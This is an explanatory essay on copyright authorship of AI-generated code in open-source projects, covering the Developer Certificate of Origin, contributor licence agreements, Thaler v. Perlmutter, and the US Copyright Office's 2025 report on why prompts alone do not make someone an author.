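# Who is the author of AI-generated code in open-source projects: copyright law, prompts and contributor certification

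## Copyright in software, open-source licences and what a contributor certifies

Anyone may use, change and pass on open-source software under its published licence. Much of this software is built from contributions by people who have never met the project's maintainers, who decide which contributions to accept. Some contributors now give an AI system a prompt (an instruction, usually in ordinary language) and submit the code it produces. Courts and copyright offices in different countries disagree about whether such a contributor is the author of the code, and projects disagree about what the contributor may truthfully certify about it. Both disputes start from rules that are older than AI systems that could write a usable patch.

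### What copyright protects in a program

US law treats a computer program as a literary work. Copyright covers what the programmer wrote, both the source code that people read and the object code that the machine runs, but not what the program does. Section 102 of the Copyright Act, in the University of Iowa's *17 U.S.C. §102. Subject matter of copyright*, protects "original works of authorship" and excludes "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation" and the like. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Computer Programs* states that the exclusion covers program logic and algorithms. So anyone may read a rival's sorting routine, learn the method and write a new routine that uses it.

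"Original" is a low bar here. The programmer must have made some creative choice independently, but the result need not be new. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court rejected the idea that hard work earns copyright.

A very small program shows how little may be left once the unprotected parts are gone:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
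```

The function checks whether a year is a leap year. The rule (every fourth year, except century years not divisible by 400) comes from the Gregorian calendar, and nobody owns it. A programmer could write it differently, with nested conditions or even a table of every leap year up to 9999. But the table would be needlessly long, and testing for divisibility by 4 first rules out three years in four. Python's grammar determines the symbols. Convention largely determines the name, and if other programs already call `is_leap_year`, the programmer cannot change the name without breaking them. Two people who had never seen each other's work could easily write the same two lines.

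The leading American analysis of this shrinkage is *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 federal appeals decision that Digital Law Online reproduces. Altai had taken about 30 percent of one version of its program OSCAR from a competitor's source code, and did not contest that this was infringement. It then rewrote the program with none of the competitor's text, and the remaining dispute was over whether the new version still copied the competitor's structure. The court said judges should break the program into levels, from individual instructions up to overall purpose, filter out whatever copyright does not protect at each level, and compare only what remains. Using that approach, it agreed with the trial judge that the rewrite did not infringe.

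The filter removes ideas, and also expression that has "merged" with an idea because there is essentially one way to express it. The judges reasoned that a task may have many solutions in theory, but efficiency may leave only one or two that a programmer would use. The filter also removes whatever is dictated by outside constraints, of which the court listed five: the hardware, compatibility with other programs, manufacturers' design standards, the demands of the industry the program serves, and accepted programming practice. Finally, it removes material in the public domain, which anyone may use without a licence.

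*Altai* was about structure, so its procedure does not transfer directly to a dispute over copied lines, but its point about merger does. The court relied on a commission that Congress had set up in the 1970s, which concluded that a later programmer may reuse specific instructions when they are "the only and essential means of accomplishing a given task". The leap-year function comes close to meeting that condition. A scheduler of two thousand lines does not, because its writer made hundreds of choices, forced by neither efficiency nor compatibility, about how to divide, order and name things. Most patches to open-source projects fall between these two examples, and a fair number of small fixes probably contain no protected expression, whoever or whatever wrote them.

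### Ownership, licences and copyleft

Copyright needs no application. Under the definitions in GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a work is created when it is first fixed in a copy, which for code means roughly when the programmer saves the file. In the United States, the work must also have a human creator, the requirement at issue in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The author owns the copyright at first, but the law does not always treat the person who wrote the code as its author. Under section 201 of the Act, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 2*, when an employee writes something within the scope of the job, the employer "is considered the author" and owns the copyright unless the two have agreed otherwise in a signed document. The client is treated as the author of a freelancer's work only if the work falls in a short list of categories, such as translations and atlases, and the parties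 agree to this in writing. The list does not mention computer programs, so a freelance programmer normally remains the author and the client needs a signed transfer to own the code.

Only the copyright holder may copy, distribute or change a work. This makes software illegal to share by default, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026). An open-source licence gives everyone standing permission to use, change and share the code on stated terms. The holder keeps the copyright but agrees not to enforce it against people who follow those terms. Only a rights holder, or someone acting with the holder's authority, can grant such a licence. A contributor who submits a former employer's code under an open-source licence without the employer's authority therefore gives the project no right to use it.

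Some licences add a condition, known as copyleft, that anyone who distributes a modified version must do so under the same licence. The best-known example is the GNU General Public License, which covers the Linux kernel. Copyleft depends entirely on copyright. A modified version still contains the original author's expression, so distributing it without the author's permission is infringement, and the licence gives that permission only to people who comply with the condition. Permissive licences such as the BSD family require little beyond keeping the copyright notice and the disclaimer of warranty.

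Open-source licences rely on copyright, so they have no effect on code that copyright does not cover. FSFE concludes that nobody has the right to attach licence terms to such code, including copyleft terms. The project may still use it, as may everyone else. The rest of the program stays protected, since the court in *Altai* noted that public-domain material remains free to use even when it is part of a copyrighted work. A copyleft project that includes unprotected code therefore can't enforce its licence on that code but can still enforce it on the rest. A BSD-licensed project loses much less because its licence imposes few conditions.

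### The Developer Certificate of Origin

Maintainers cannot investigate who wrote each patch and who employs that person, so many projects ask the contributor for a statement. The most common is the Developer Certificate of Origin, or DCO, which began with the Linux kernel in 2004. The SCO Group, a software company, had asserted that the kernel contained its code without permission. Both the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* and the original proposal, Torvalds's *[RFD] Explicitly documenting patch submission* (2004), trace the certificate to the litigation over that claim. Torvalds complained that rebutting SCO had meant searching mailing-list archives back to 1992.

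Linus Torvalds wanted a record of the route each patch had taken. Most patches reached him through the maintainers of the kernel's subsystems, so he knew and trusted the last sender but often not the person who had written the code. He said, "This is not about proving authorship - it's about documenting the process." One developer objected that anyone who submits a patch has already agreed to all this by submitting it. Torvalds answered that this had been implied before, and that the only change was to put it in writing.

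By the current text, version 1.1, a contributor certifies that at least one of clauses (a) to (c) is true, without having to specify which, and also accepts clause (d):

- (a) The contributor created the contribution "in whole or in part" and has the right to submit it under the open-source licence indicated in the file.
- (b) The contribution is based on earlier work that, "to the best of my knowledge", is under a suitable open-source licence, and that licence gives the contributor the right to submit the work, with any modifications, under the same licence (or under another, if the contributor has permission).
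- (c) Somebody who certified (a), (b) or (c) passed the contribution directly to the contributor, who has not modified it.
- (d) The contribution and the record of it are public, and the project may keep and redistribute that record indefinitely, including the contributor's name and address.

Clause (d) was not in the 2004 proposal. The Linux Foundation says it is meant to set expectations about personal data, with European data-protection law in mind.

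None of the four clauses of the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) uses the words "author", "original" or "copyright". Clause (a) comes closest with "created", but the contributor need only have created part of the contribution. The licensing clauses all ultimately concern the right to submit it. The DCO is also legally weaker than it may look, as the Linux Foundation describes it as a one-way statement by the contributor, not a contract or a licence. The project receives the same rights under the file's licence as everyone else.

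A contributor makes the statement by adding a line to the commit message, the note that accompanies a change in git, the version-control program most projects use. The line reads "Signed-off-by:" followed by a name and an e-mail address, and git adds it if the contributor types `git commit -s`. Many projects run a bot that blocks changes without it. Each maintainer who passes the patch along adds another such line underneath, and together the lines form the chain Torvalds wanted.

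### Contributor licence agreements

Other projects require a contributor licence agreement (CLA), a contract in which the contributor grants rights to the organisation behind the project and makes promises about the work. The Apache Software Foundation's *Individual Contributor License Agreement* is a widely copied model. Its signer grants the foundation, and everyone who receives the software, a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence and a licence to any of the signer's patents that the contribution would infringe. The DCO contains neither grant. Signing the Apache agreement once covers all the signer's contributions, "present and future", while a DCO sign-off covers a single commit.

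The promises are also more demanding. In section 5, the signer represents that "each of Your Contributions is Your original creation" and agrees to disclose any third-party licence or restriction they personally know about. Under section 4, if the signer's employer has rights in the code, the signer must have its permission or a waiver, or the employer must have signed its own corporate agreement. Section 7 allows the signer to submit work that is not their original creation, but only separately, with full details of its source and a conspicuous label naming the third party it came from.

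Someone who fixes another person's openly licensed code can certify clause (b) of the DCO without having created most of the text. Under the Apache agreement, the same person must keep the borrowed part separate and label it. The agreement also defines a "Contribution" as an "original work of authorship", the phrase section 102 uses for what copyright protects. Read literally, code with no author in law would not be a Contribution, so the licence grant would not cover it. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Contributor Agreements*, maintainers and people making large contributions must sign the agreement, while a clause of the Apache licence itself covers small contributions.

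The extra certainty of a contributor licence agreement (CLA) requires more paperwork, and OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project, decided it was no longer worth the effort. Its technical committee asked for the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) instead in 2014. The foundation board agreed to drop the CLA eleven years later, according to OpenStack's *Replace CLA with DCO for all contributions* (2025), which describes the agreement as cumbersome.

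### Three roles on one patch

The copyright author, the name in git's author field and the person who signs off can be three different parties. Suppose a programmer adds the leap-year function to a project, and git records this:

```
Author: Dana Holt <dana@example.com>

    calendar: add leap-year test

    Signed-off-by: Dana Holt <dana@example.com>
    Signed-off-by: Piotr Lis <piotr@example.org>
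```

Holt wrote the function at work, for a company that makes satellite parts. Under US law the company is the copyright author, if those two lines attract any copyright, but the record doesn't name it. Git took the author field from the settings on Holt's computer. Holt and Lis, a maintainer who passed the patch on but wrote none of it, both certified the DCO by signing off. If an AI system had written both lines, the record would look the same unless Holt chose to disclose the tool or the project required disclosure, as the Linux kernel does.

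In the summer of 2026, the developers of RTEMS, an open-source operating system for embedded devices, argued at length about these roles after reviewers of a patch asked for a declaration of AI use. Huber (2026), in *Adopt a Developer Certificate of Origin and an AI disclosure tag*, replied that the underlying problem was provenance, meaning where code comes from and under what licence, and that contributors can submit code they have no right to submit whether or not they use an AI tool. He had found sign-offs in 118 of the project's last 2,000 commits, but because RTEMS had never adopted the DCO, they did not refer to any written certification. He proposed adopting the certificate, requiring a human sign-off on every commit, and using the kernel's tag to disclose AI assistance.

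Some of the thread discussed whether git's author field made a separate sign-off unnecessary. Mauderer argued that it did not, because git requires an author for every commit, whether or not that person has accepted any of the project's rules. The project requires the sign-off, and the contributor adds it deliberately. Several people in the thread also wanted cryptographic signatures for security. These help to establish who made a commit but, as Huber pointed out, do not record what that person claimed about it.

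In the same thread, Takhar (2026) asked Huber to open a separate issue for the disclosure tag, but thought the certificate and the sign-off were redundant. Takhar argued that RTEMS has a licence, that anyone who adds a commit accepts it, and that the person who commits the code is responsible for it even if "ai wrote it". Takhar also objected that a dishonest contributor can sign off falsely, and that unpaid maintainers would be doing extra work for the benefit of companies. This resembles the objection Torvalds met in 2004, and much of it is right. Contributors have a duty to respect other people's copyright whether or not they sign off, and Huber conceded that the process does little to stop bad actors.

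Johnson (2026) replied that if somebody sues, the project has evidence that the contributor stated a right to hand over the code when submitting it. Johnson also called this accepting legal responsibility, which is more than the Linux Foundation claims for a one-way statement, but the argument about evidence doesn't depend on that claim. Mauderer also found a flaw in the argument that the existing terms suffice. The terms of the RTEMS code-hosting site declare all submitted code to be under the two-clause BSD licence, but the project's repositories also hold material under the three-clause BSD, Apache and Creative Commons licences. The DCO avoids this mismatch because it refers to whatever licence the file indicates. The participants were still arguing in mid-August.

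None of them needed to settle who the copyright author of a patch was, and in practice a sign-off can be acceptable even when the patch has no such author. Holt's function may be too slight for copyright to protect, but she created it, her employer agreed to release it, and nobody else has a claim on it, so most projects would accept her certification without question. A strict reader could object that clause (a) refers to a right to submit the code "under the open source license", and that on the FSFE's reasoning nobody can license unprotected code. This objection matters more when the unprotected code is a whole program. Conversely, a freelancer who wrote a program and then signed the copyright over to a client is its author but has no right to submit it without the client's permission.

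coreboot's *Contributing*, the contribution rules of a firmware project, keeps the two matters apart in so many words: the submitter bears the burden of having the necessary rights, while the ownership and copyright status of the contribution, AI tools included, are outside the project's control. A patch that an AI system wrote thus raises both questions, whether copyright law treats the programmer as its author and what the programmer may truthfully certify, and a "no" to the first does not by itself answer the second.

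## Thaler v. Perlmutter: a work with no human author

The human authorship requirement is the rule that copyright protects only what a human created. The main American court case testing it concerned a picture rather than a program. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system he called the Creativity Machine, which generated an image he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He applied to register the copyright with the U.S. Copyright Office. Owning a copyright doesn't require registration, but the owner of an American work generally cannot sue an infringer until the Office has registered the work or refused to, so the Office's view of who can be an author matters in practice.

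### What Thaler wrote on the form

In his copyright application, Thaler listed the Creativity Machine as the author and named himself only as the claimant. He gave "ownership of the machine" as the reason the copyright was his and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". These entries affected the outcome, but the application's date, on which the sources differ, did not. The D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) gives 19 May 2019, while the Copyright Office's Review Board gave 3 November 2018 in a decision quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*.

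The Office refused because "a human being did not create the work". Thaler asked it to reconsider twice, the maximum allowed. He agreed that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship" but argued that requiring a human author was unconstitutional and had no basis in the statute or the case law. The Office had cited an 1884 Supreme Court decision on whether a photograph can have an author, and Thaler replied that opinions "from the Gilded Age" could not settle the status of computer-generated works. The Review Board issued the final refusal in February 2022, relying on what it called his representation that an AI had made the picture with no creative contribution from a person.

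Thaler then sued the Office and its head, Shira Perlmutter, in the federal district court in Washington. There he newly argued that he was the author because he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". In August 2023 Judge Beryl Howell held that he had waived this argument by not making it to the Office. Because he had described the work to the Office as autonomously generated by a computer, she considered only whether such a work could be copyrighted. She ruled that it could not, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright".

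### How the appeals court read the statute

The D.C. Circuit affirmed on 18 March 2025, in an opinion by Judge Patricia Millett reported at 130 F.4th 1039. The Copyright Act does not define "author". Thaler offered a dictionary definition, "one that originates or creates something", which a machine could satisfy. Millett asked instead what the word must mean if the rest of the Act is to make sense, and worked through the provisions that depend on it:

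- Under section 201(a), copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so the author must be able to own property.
- Section 302(a) sets the usual term at the author's life plus 70 years. Machines do not have lives in this sense.
- Section 203 gives a dead author's right to cancel an old transfer of copyright to the surviving spouse, children or grandchildren.
- A transfer of ownership under section 204(a) needs the owner's signature.
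- Section 104(a) protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and a machine has neither.
- Section 101 defines a joint work by the authors' intention to merge their contributions, and machines, in the court's view, "do not intend anything".

The court also noted that the Act treats machines as things people use. Section 117, for instance, refers to a machine's owner, who may have it repaired.

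Some of these points are weak on their own. Many human authors die childless, and Millett acknowledged that married women in the nineteenth century were authors of copyrighted books even though the law did not let them own the copyright. She therefore said the court was not holding that any single provision states a necessary condition for authorship. Her argument rests on the provisions taken together, which would make little sense if the author were a machine, since the Act provides, for example, for an author's widow.

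Thaler's best reply was that companies have no surviving spouses either, yet the Act lets them be authors. Under the Act, an employer "is considered the author" of what an employee writes on the job. Millett answered that a human employee creates the work, and the law instantly transfers the authorship to the employer. If Congress had thought companies could be authors in the ordinary sense, she reasoned, it would have written that they "are" the author, not that they are "considered" the author.

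The same reasoning defeated Thaler's claim that the Creativity Machine was his employee and the picture a work made for hire. Work-for-hire rules decide who gets the copyright in a work that qualifies for one. To qualify, the work must be an "original work of authorship" under section 102, and since "authorship" refers to human beings, the hired creator must be human too. Howell had reasoned that the machine never had a copyright to pass on. The Review Board had also said that Thaler and the machine had no contract.

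In *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Thaler's lawyer, Abbott (2026), pointed the Supreme Court to two further passages in the Act. Its definition of a "United States work" covers works whose authors are all "legal entities", and it defines an anonymous work as one "of which no natural person is identified as author". Neither helps Thaler much. Employers count as authors throughout the Act, so a definition that sorts works by their authors' location has to mention companies, and a machine isn't a legal entity anyway. Read in full, the definition of an anonymous work concerns whose name appears on the copies, so it includes a novel that a person wrote but published without a name on the cover.

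### The rule's history for computers

Millett's second argument was that "author" already had a settled meaning when Congress passed the present Act in 1976. In its annual report for the year to June 1965, the Copyright Office wrote that the "crucial question" about computers was whether a person had essentially created the work, "with the computer merely being an assisting instrument", or whether a machine had thought up and produced the expression itself. In 1973 the Office adopted a formal rule in its manual of registration practice, which required works to "owe their origin to a human agent".

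In 1974 Congress set up the National Commission on New Technology Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), on which the court in *Altai* later relied, to study copyright and new technology, including works made with computers. Its *Final Report*, published in 1978, found "no reasonable basis" for thinking that a computer contributes any authorship to such works. The report compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and concluded that Congress did not need to change existing law.

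The commission also wrote that the "obvious answer is that the author is one who employs the computer", provided the person put in at least minimal creative effort when the work was produced. According to a footnote, the Office already registered music composed with a computer only if the applicant had exercised enough control over its production to count as the author.

This history supports the court's reading, though less firmly than the text does, because the report appeared two years after the Act. To address that delay, Millett cited summaries of the commission's meetings in 1975 and 1976, in which no member had suggested that a computer could be an author. She also noted that Congress left the authorship provisions alone when it amended the rules on programs in 1980. Abbott objected that nothing can be inferred from Congress's silence, quoting an earlier Supreme Court decision on the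 same Act.

A bigger difficulty in applying the 1978 report to code is that the commission assumed the user's directions determined the result. It denied computers any authorship because a computer does "only what it is directed to do", and by the method laid down for it. It had heard that machines able to create works independently were too speculative to consider, and cited a letter from the AI researcher John McCarthy on the point. A coding agent that receives a two-line bug report and chooses its own data structures does not fit the commission's description. The report is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for a developer who wants to be "one who employs the computer".

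### What the Supreme Court did

Thaler asked the Supreme Court to take the case in October 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2026), he asked whether copyright can cover AI output made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case without deciding whether AI-generated works can have copyright. Readers could easily mistake this for a ruling that they cannot, and some headlines encouraged the mistake. Bomboy (2026) correctly reported that the Court had acted without comment, but the article's title, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, reads like a judgment. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* correctly noted that the case covers one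 extreme scenario, but it also called the refusal a "ruling".

The Court made no ruling on copyright. It chooses most of its cases, and it takes one if four of the nine justices want to. Justice Felix Frankfurter explained in 1950 that a refusal "simply means that fewer than four members of the Court" thought review desirable. The justices who voted against review may have had different reasons. The record may be unclear, the petition late, or the question one that lower courts should work on for longer. It was also impractical for the Court to explain its refusals, since in one term of that period it turned away 1,260 petitions and decided 260 cases. A refusal therefore sets no precedent and implies neither approval nor disapproval of the lower court's decision.

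That decision remains in force. The refusal leaves it "standing, and unaddressed by the Supreme Court", as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) puts it. It binds the federal trial court in Washington, but courts elsewhere can choose whether to follow it. They have little reason to reject its central point, since the appeals court in Chicago had already held in 2011 that authors "must be human". The Copyright Office applies the rule to applicants nationwide. In January 2026 it cited Thaler's case to a court in Colorado in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its answer to the artist Jason Allen, who claims authorship of an image he prompted an AI to generate.

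### What the courts left open

The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, because it could resolve the case under the statute. More importantly for programmers, it did not decide whether building and using the machine made Thaler the author. Howell had found that he gave up that argument, and he disputed her finding in only one sentence of his opening brief on appeal.

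Abbott told the Supreme Court that Thaler had disclaimed only "traditional" human authorship, and that the phrase about no creative contribution was the Office's own. He has a point about the wording, but Thaler had listed the machine as the sole author. The government's lawyers, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), relied on this in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, arguing that the case raised only the question of whether a machine can be an author, not how much a person must contribute. They added that by January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works that incorporate AI-generated material.

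One passage of Millett's opinion looks more favorable to people who use AI. She wrote that the rule requires only that the author be a human being, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Read alone, this could make every user an author. It could also make the engineers who built the tool authors, which suggests that she was listing candidates without a test in mind for choosing among them. She called disagreements over how much the AI had contributed to a person's work "neither here nor there" in this case. The passage was not necessary to the result, so it does not bind later courts, though they may find it persuasive.

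### Code from an agent, and code from a developer with a tool

If a company leaves a coding agent running on its open-source project, the agent might look for failing tests, decide how to fix them and commit the changes without anyone at the company shaping, selecting or editing what it writes. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, that code has no author and so no copyright. The company can't claim it as an employer. The agent's vendor would also struggle to claim it, since CONTU treated authorship of a program as entirely separate from authorship of what somebody produces with it. The project's licence therefore can't restrict the use of the fixes, only of the human-written code around them.

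In *SCOTUS Declines to Hear LLM-Backed AI Case Regarding Copyright*, written for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, Kühn (2026) warns against assuming that a case about an image applies to software. The warning makes sense for how much of a work copyright protects, because copyright excludes some material in programs that it would protect in pictures, but it makes less sense for whether the author must be human. The word "author" in section 102 applies to both programs and pictures, and Millett's reasoning does not depend on the work being visual.

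The harder problem is establishing what a person contributed. Somebody usually chose the agent's task, and may also have described the fix in detail or picked one of several attempts. Thaler's case was simple because he had told the Copyright Office that no person made any such contribution. Naming only an agent in git's author field is a similar but less formal statement. The field does not determine legal authorship, but a defendant accused of copying the code could cite it as evidence.

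The case does not decide whether a developer who directs an AI tool is the author of its output. The court described Thaler's picture as generated autonomously by a machine, and declined to consider his later claim that he had given it instructions. Kühn writes that the picture came from a large language model "solely through prompts", which would make the decision a precedent about prompting, but the opinion contains no such finding. The court left open whether prompts can make someone an author. The Copyright Office thinks that with present technology prompts alone do not.

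Kühn is more convincing about how open-source developers usually work. They start from a large existing codebase, prompt an agent for changes, and then rework the output until it is fit to submit. The court did not consider this reworking, and nothing in its opinion would deny a developer copyright in original code written or restructured by hand. That copyright might not extend to generated lines the developer left unchanged, and a patch may contain many of them.

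## The US Copyright Office's 2025 report: why prompts alone do not make an author

Thaler had told the Copyright Office that nobody shaped his picture, so the courts never had to decide whether shaping the output by writing prompts makes someone its author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) gives the fullest official answer in the United States. The Office asked for public comments in 2023 and received more than 10,000, about half of which dealt with copyright in AI output. The Office concluded that, with the AI systems generally available in January 2025, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output.

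The report shows how the Office is likely to treat an application for registration, but it is neither a statute nor a judgment. The Office expects the courts to develop the rule further, partly by reviewing the Office's decisions.

The Office had already taken this view in March 2023, when its guidance to applicants compared prompts to "instructions to a commissioned artist". *The Copyright Office and the First Two AI Reports* (Townsend Gard and Mgbojikwe, 2025) reprints long passages of that guidance. In the Office's example, a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. She can expect a recognisable poem on that subject in roughly that style, but the system determines the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line. The 2025 report gives fuller reasons and replies to people who disagreed.

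### The argument and the cat

The reasoning builds on the distinction between idea and expression. In outline:

1. The author of a work is the person who turns an idea into a fixed expression.
2. Prompts essentially convey ideas. A very detailed prompt may also contain expression that the user wants, but it does not control what the system does with it.
3. The system determines most of the expression in the output. It fills in whatever the prompt leaves open and sometimes ignores what the prompt asks for.
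4. The same prompt can produce many different outputs.
5. The user therefore lacks control over how the idea is expressed, and the prompt alone does not make the user the author.

A creative enough prompt may have its own copyright as a piece of writing, but that copyright does not cover what the system produces in response.

To illustrate the third step, the U.S. Copyright Office gave Google's Gemini a prompt for a professional photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather. The prompt also included highly detailed wood and about a dozen instructions on lighting, focus and composition. Gemini produced a cat with glasses and a pipe but left out the detailed wooden surroundings. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or expression, or any clothes under the robe, so the system supplied them. It also added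 an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

The choices that the prompt never mentioned are stronger evidence for the Office than the instruction that Gemini ignored. One picture from one system is only an illustration, and a better image generator might have included the wood, but it would still have had to pick a breed.

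The fourth step matters less than it seems to, because the U.S. Copyright Office wrote that authorship depends on how much control a person has, not on whether that person could predict the result. Some systems let the user fix a seed, a number that starts the generation process, and then return nearly the same output each time. A developer who does this may get the same function twice without having chosen how it is written. Jackson Pollock could not predict where every drop of paint would land, but the Office treats him as the author of his paintings because he chose the colours and layers and applied the paint with his own movements. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step, a factual claim about what today's systems leave to the user.

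Some commenters disputed that claim. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person who gives enough detail for the output to reflect their own original conception should count as its author. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, thought prompts might meet that standard, but only rarely. The Office accepted that its answer could change if the technology does, but did not think any generally available system had yet justified a different one.

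### The sculptor and the hired programmer

The first step comes largely from *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a dispute over a sculpture that a nonprofit organisation had conceived and commissioned an artist to make. Both claimed the copyright. The Supreme Court described the author as "the party who actually creates the work", meaning the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression. The artist was an author because he had sketched the design and executed it. The D.C. Circuit had earlier told the trial court to consider whether the organisation was a joint author too. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the appeals court made clear that commissioning the sculpture and giving detailed suggestions would not be enough to make it one.

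In its footnotes, the Office cites a case closer to programming, *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), in which a company claimed to be an author of software it had commissioned. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected the claim. It wrote that "the supplier of an idea is no more an 'author' of a program" than whoever supplies the disk that holds it. Describing "what the commissioned work should do or look like" did not make the company a joint author. Most prompts to a coding tool are descriptions of this kind.

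Courts sometimes treat the person giving instructions as the author. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man had asked a printer to rescale and print a collection of maps, and had directed the work in specific detail. Another appeals court held that he was the author because the printer had not changed the substance of his expression. It required that the person carrying out the instructions do only "rote or mechanical transcription". A developer who dictates a function to an AI system line by line is in a similar position, while one who asks for "a faster parser" is closer to the client in *Payday*.

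The Office acknowledged that the analogy with commissioning is imperfect. A client can oversee a human artist and understand the artist's contribution, whereas commenters described AI systems as black boxes. This difference is less convincing for code, since a developer can read each edit as it appears and stop the tool. A more important difference is that an AI system cannot hold a copyright, whereas the sculptor in *Reid* could, whether or not the organisation had one. The AI system's output therefore has no author unless the prompter is its author.

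Some commenters wanted Congress to fill that gap with a new kind of right. The Office advised against it because AI companies already have patents, trade secrets and copyright in their own software, and because extra protection for machine output could harm human authors if that output crowded their work out of the market.

### Prompting again and accepting the result

Few developers stop at the first output. They run the code, tell the model what is wrong and prompt again, perhaps dozens of times. One commenter compared this to a painter who keeps reworking a canvas until it matches the picture in their head. The U.S. Copyright Office replied that effort does not entitle someone to copyright, as the Supreme Court held in *Feist*. It added that a revised prompt works in the same way as the first one, so the user is only "re-rolling" the dice and getting more outputs to choose from.

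Other commenters argued that users become authors by adopting an output they like. This theory goes back to a 1951 decision about engravings, in which an appeals court speculated that an engraver startled by thunder might make an accidental mark, like it, and claim copyright in the result. The Office did not accept that adoption alone is enough for AI output, and agreed with commenters that selecting a single output is not a creative act. Law professor Daniel Gervais had told the Office that someone who goes to a gallery looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, does not become its painter. Similarly, a maintainer who reviews human contributors' patches and chooses which to merge is not usually considered the author of the merged patches.

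The dice comparison fits some kinds of re-prompting better than others. If a developer writes "try again", the system may well produce something unrelated to its first attempt. If the developer asks it to move the retry logic into a separate function, called before the upload starts, and keep everything else, much of the earlier code will probably survive, and the developer has made a decision about its structure. One such decision may be too small or too functional for copyright, but the Office's comparison does not account for the cumulative effect of fifty of them.

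In *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, the lawyer Sookman (2025) made a broader version of this objection. US law can protect an original combination of ideas and a work's structure, such as a novel's plot and sequence, even if a copier takes none of the sentences. He argued that if a detailed prompt contains such a structure and the output follows it, the user should have rights in that structure. He also thought that repeatedly rejecting unsuitable outputs could show enough control for authorship, and that an output need not follow every instruction, since copyright can cover part of a work.

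Applying Sookman's argument to programs again requires the filter that the court used in *Altai*. A design document that divides a program into modules and sets out how they exchange data may contain some structure that survives the filter. Sookman accepts that the resulting copyright would be "thin" and cover only what came from the prompt. Similarly, the Office allows people rights in their own work when it remains visible in the output. Sookman and the Office disagree mainly about whether a written description can be such a work.

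### Three ways to hold rights in the output

The Office described three situations in which a person who uses AI can hold copyright in part of the result or in the arrangement of its parts.

In the first, people put their own work into the system and it remains perceptible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with flowers by hand and had an AI system turn it into a realistic image, *Rose Enigma*. The mask's outline, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems were still visible. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the work, but only for the human drawing that was "clearly perceptible" in it. Kashtanova had disclaimed the rest, including the realistic lips and the lighting. The Office's Review Board refused to register *Suryast*, an image made by applying the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's photograph, because the photograph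 was not clearly visible in the result.

A developer who gives an AI system a function and asks it to add logging is in much the same position as Kashtanova, because most of the original lines will remain. Translating a program from Python to Rust is harder to classify, because every line may be replaced even if much of the structure remains. The Office gave the example of a story that an AI system converts from the first person to the third, which suggests that a close translation would preserve the original author's rights. A loose translation might be refused registration, as *Suryast* was.

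The second possibility is to modify the output creatively, which gives the person copyright in the changes but not in the generated material underneath. The Office's example was an image tool that lets a user select part of a meadow scene and replace the trail with a stream. It wrote that such tools can let the user control individual creative elements in a way that prompts alone do not. But the user of this tool makes the change by submitting another prompt. In *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025), on his blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the law professor Edward Lee welcomed the Office's position on editing but denied that editing can be separated from iterative prompting. His objection is reasonable, at least for a developer who repeatedly re-prompts for one part of a file and leaves the rest unchanged.

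Finally, a person can hold copyright in a creative selection and arrangement of generated material. In 2023 the Office decided that the applicant's copyright in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* covered the text and the arrangement of text and pictures, but not the individual pictures, which the AI image generator Midjourney had made. Arranging only two or three elements is generally not enough. A programmer who chose among hundreds of generated functions and organised them into a library might qualify, unless the programming language or an existing interface required that arrangement.

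### Software in the report

None of the report's worked examples is a program, although in 2023 the Office had held a listening session on literary works "including software", which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* lists among its events. Software comes up mostly in passing and in the footnotes:

- The Office names computer programs among the types of work to which copyright has expanded.
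- To support the claim that outputs vary, it cites a study of how ChatGPT's code differs between runs with an identical prompt.
- Its cases on contributions that fall short of authorship include *Payday* and two other disputes over programs, *Whelan v. Jaslow* and *Ashton-Tate v. Ross*.
- Commenters' examples of computer-assisted work include detecting errors in code, refactoring it (reorganising it without changing what it does) and translating it into another programming language.
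- A footnote on editing tools mentions ChatGPT's "canvas", in which users can edit generated text or code, highlight a passage and request particular changes.
- Microsoft and its code-hosting company GitHub argued that uncertainty about protection undermines the commercial value of work made with AI tools. The Office answered this kind of concern by saying that merely assistive uses do not affect copyright.

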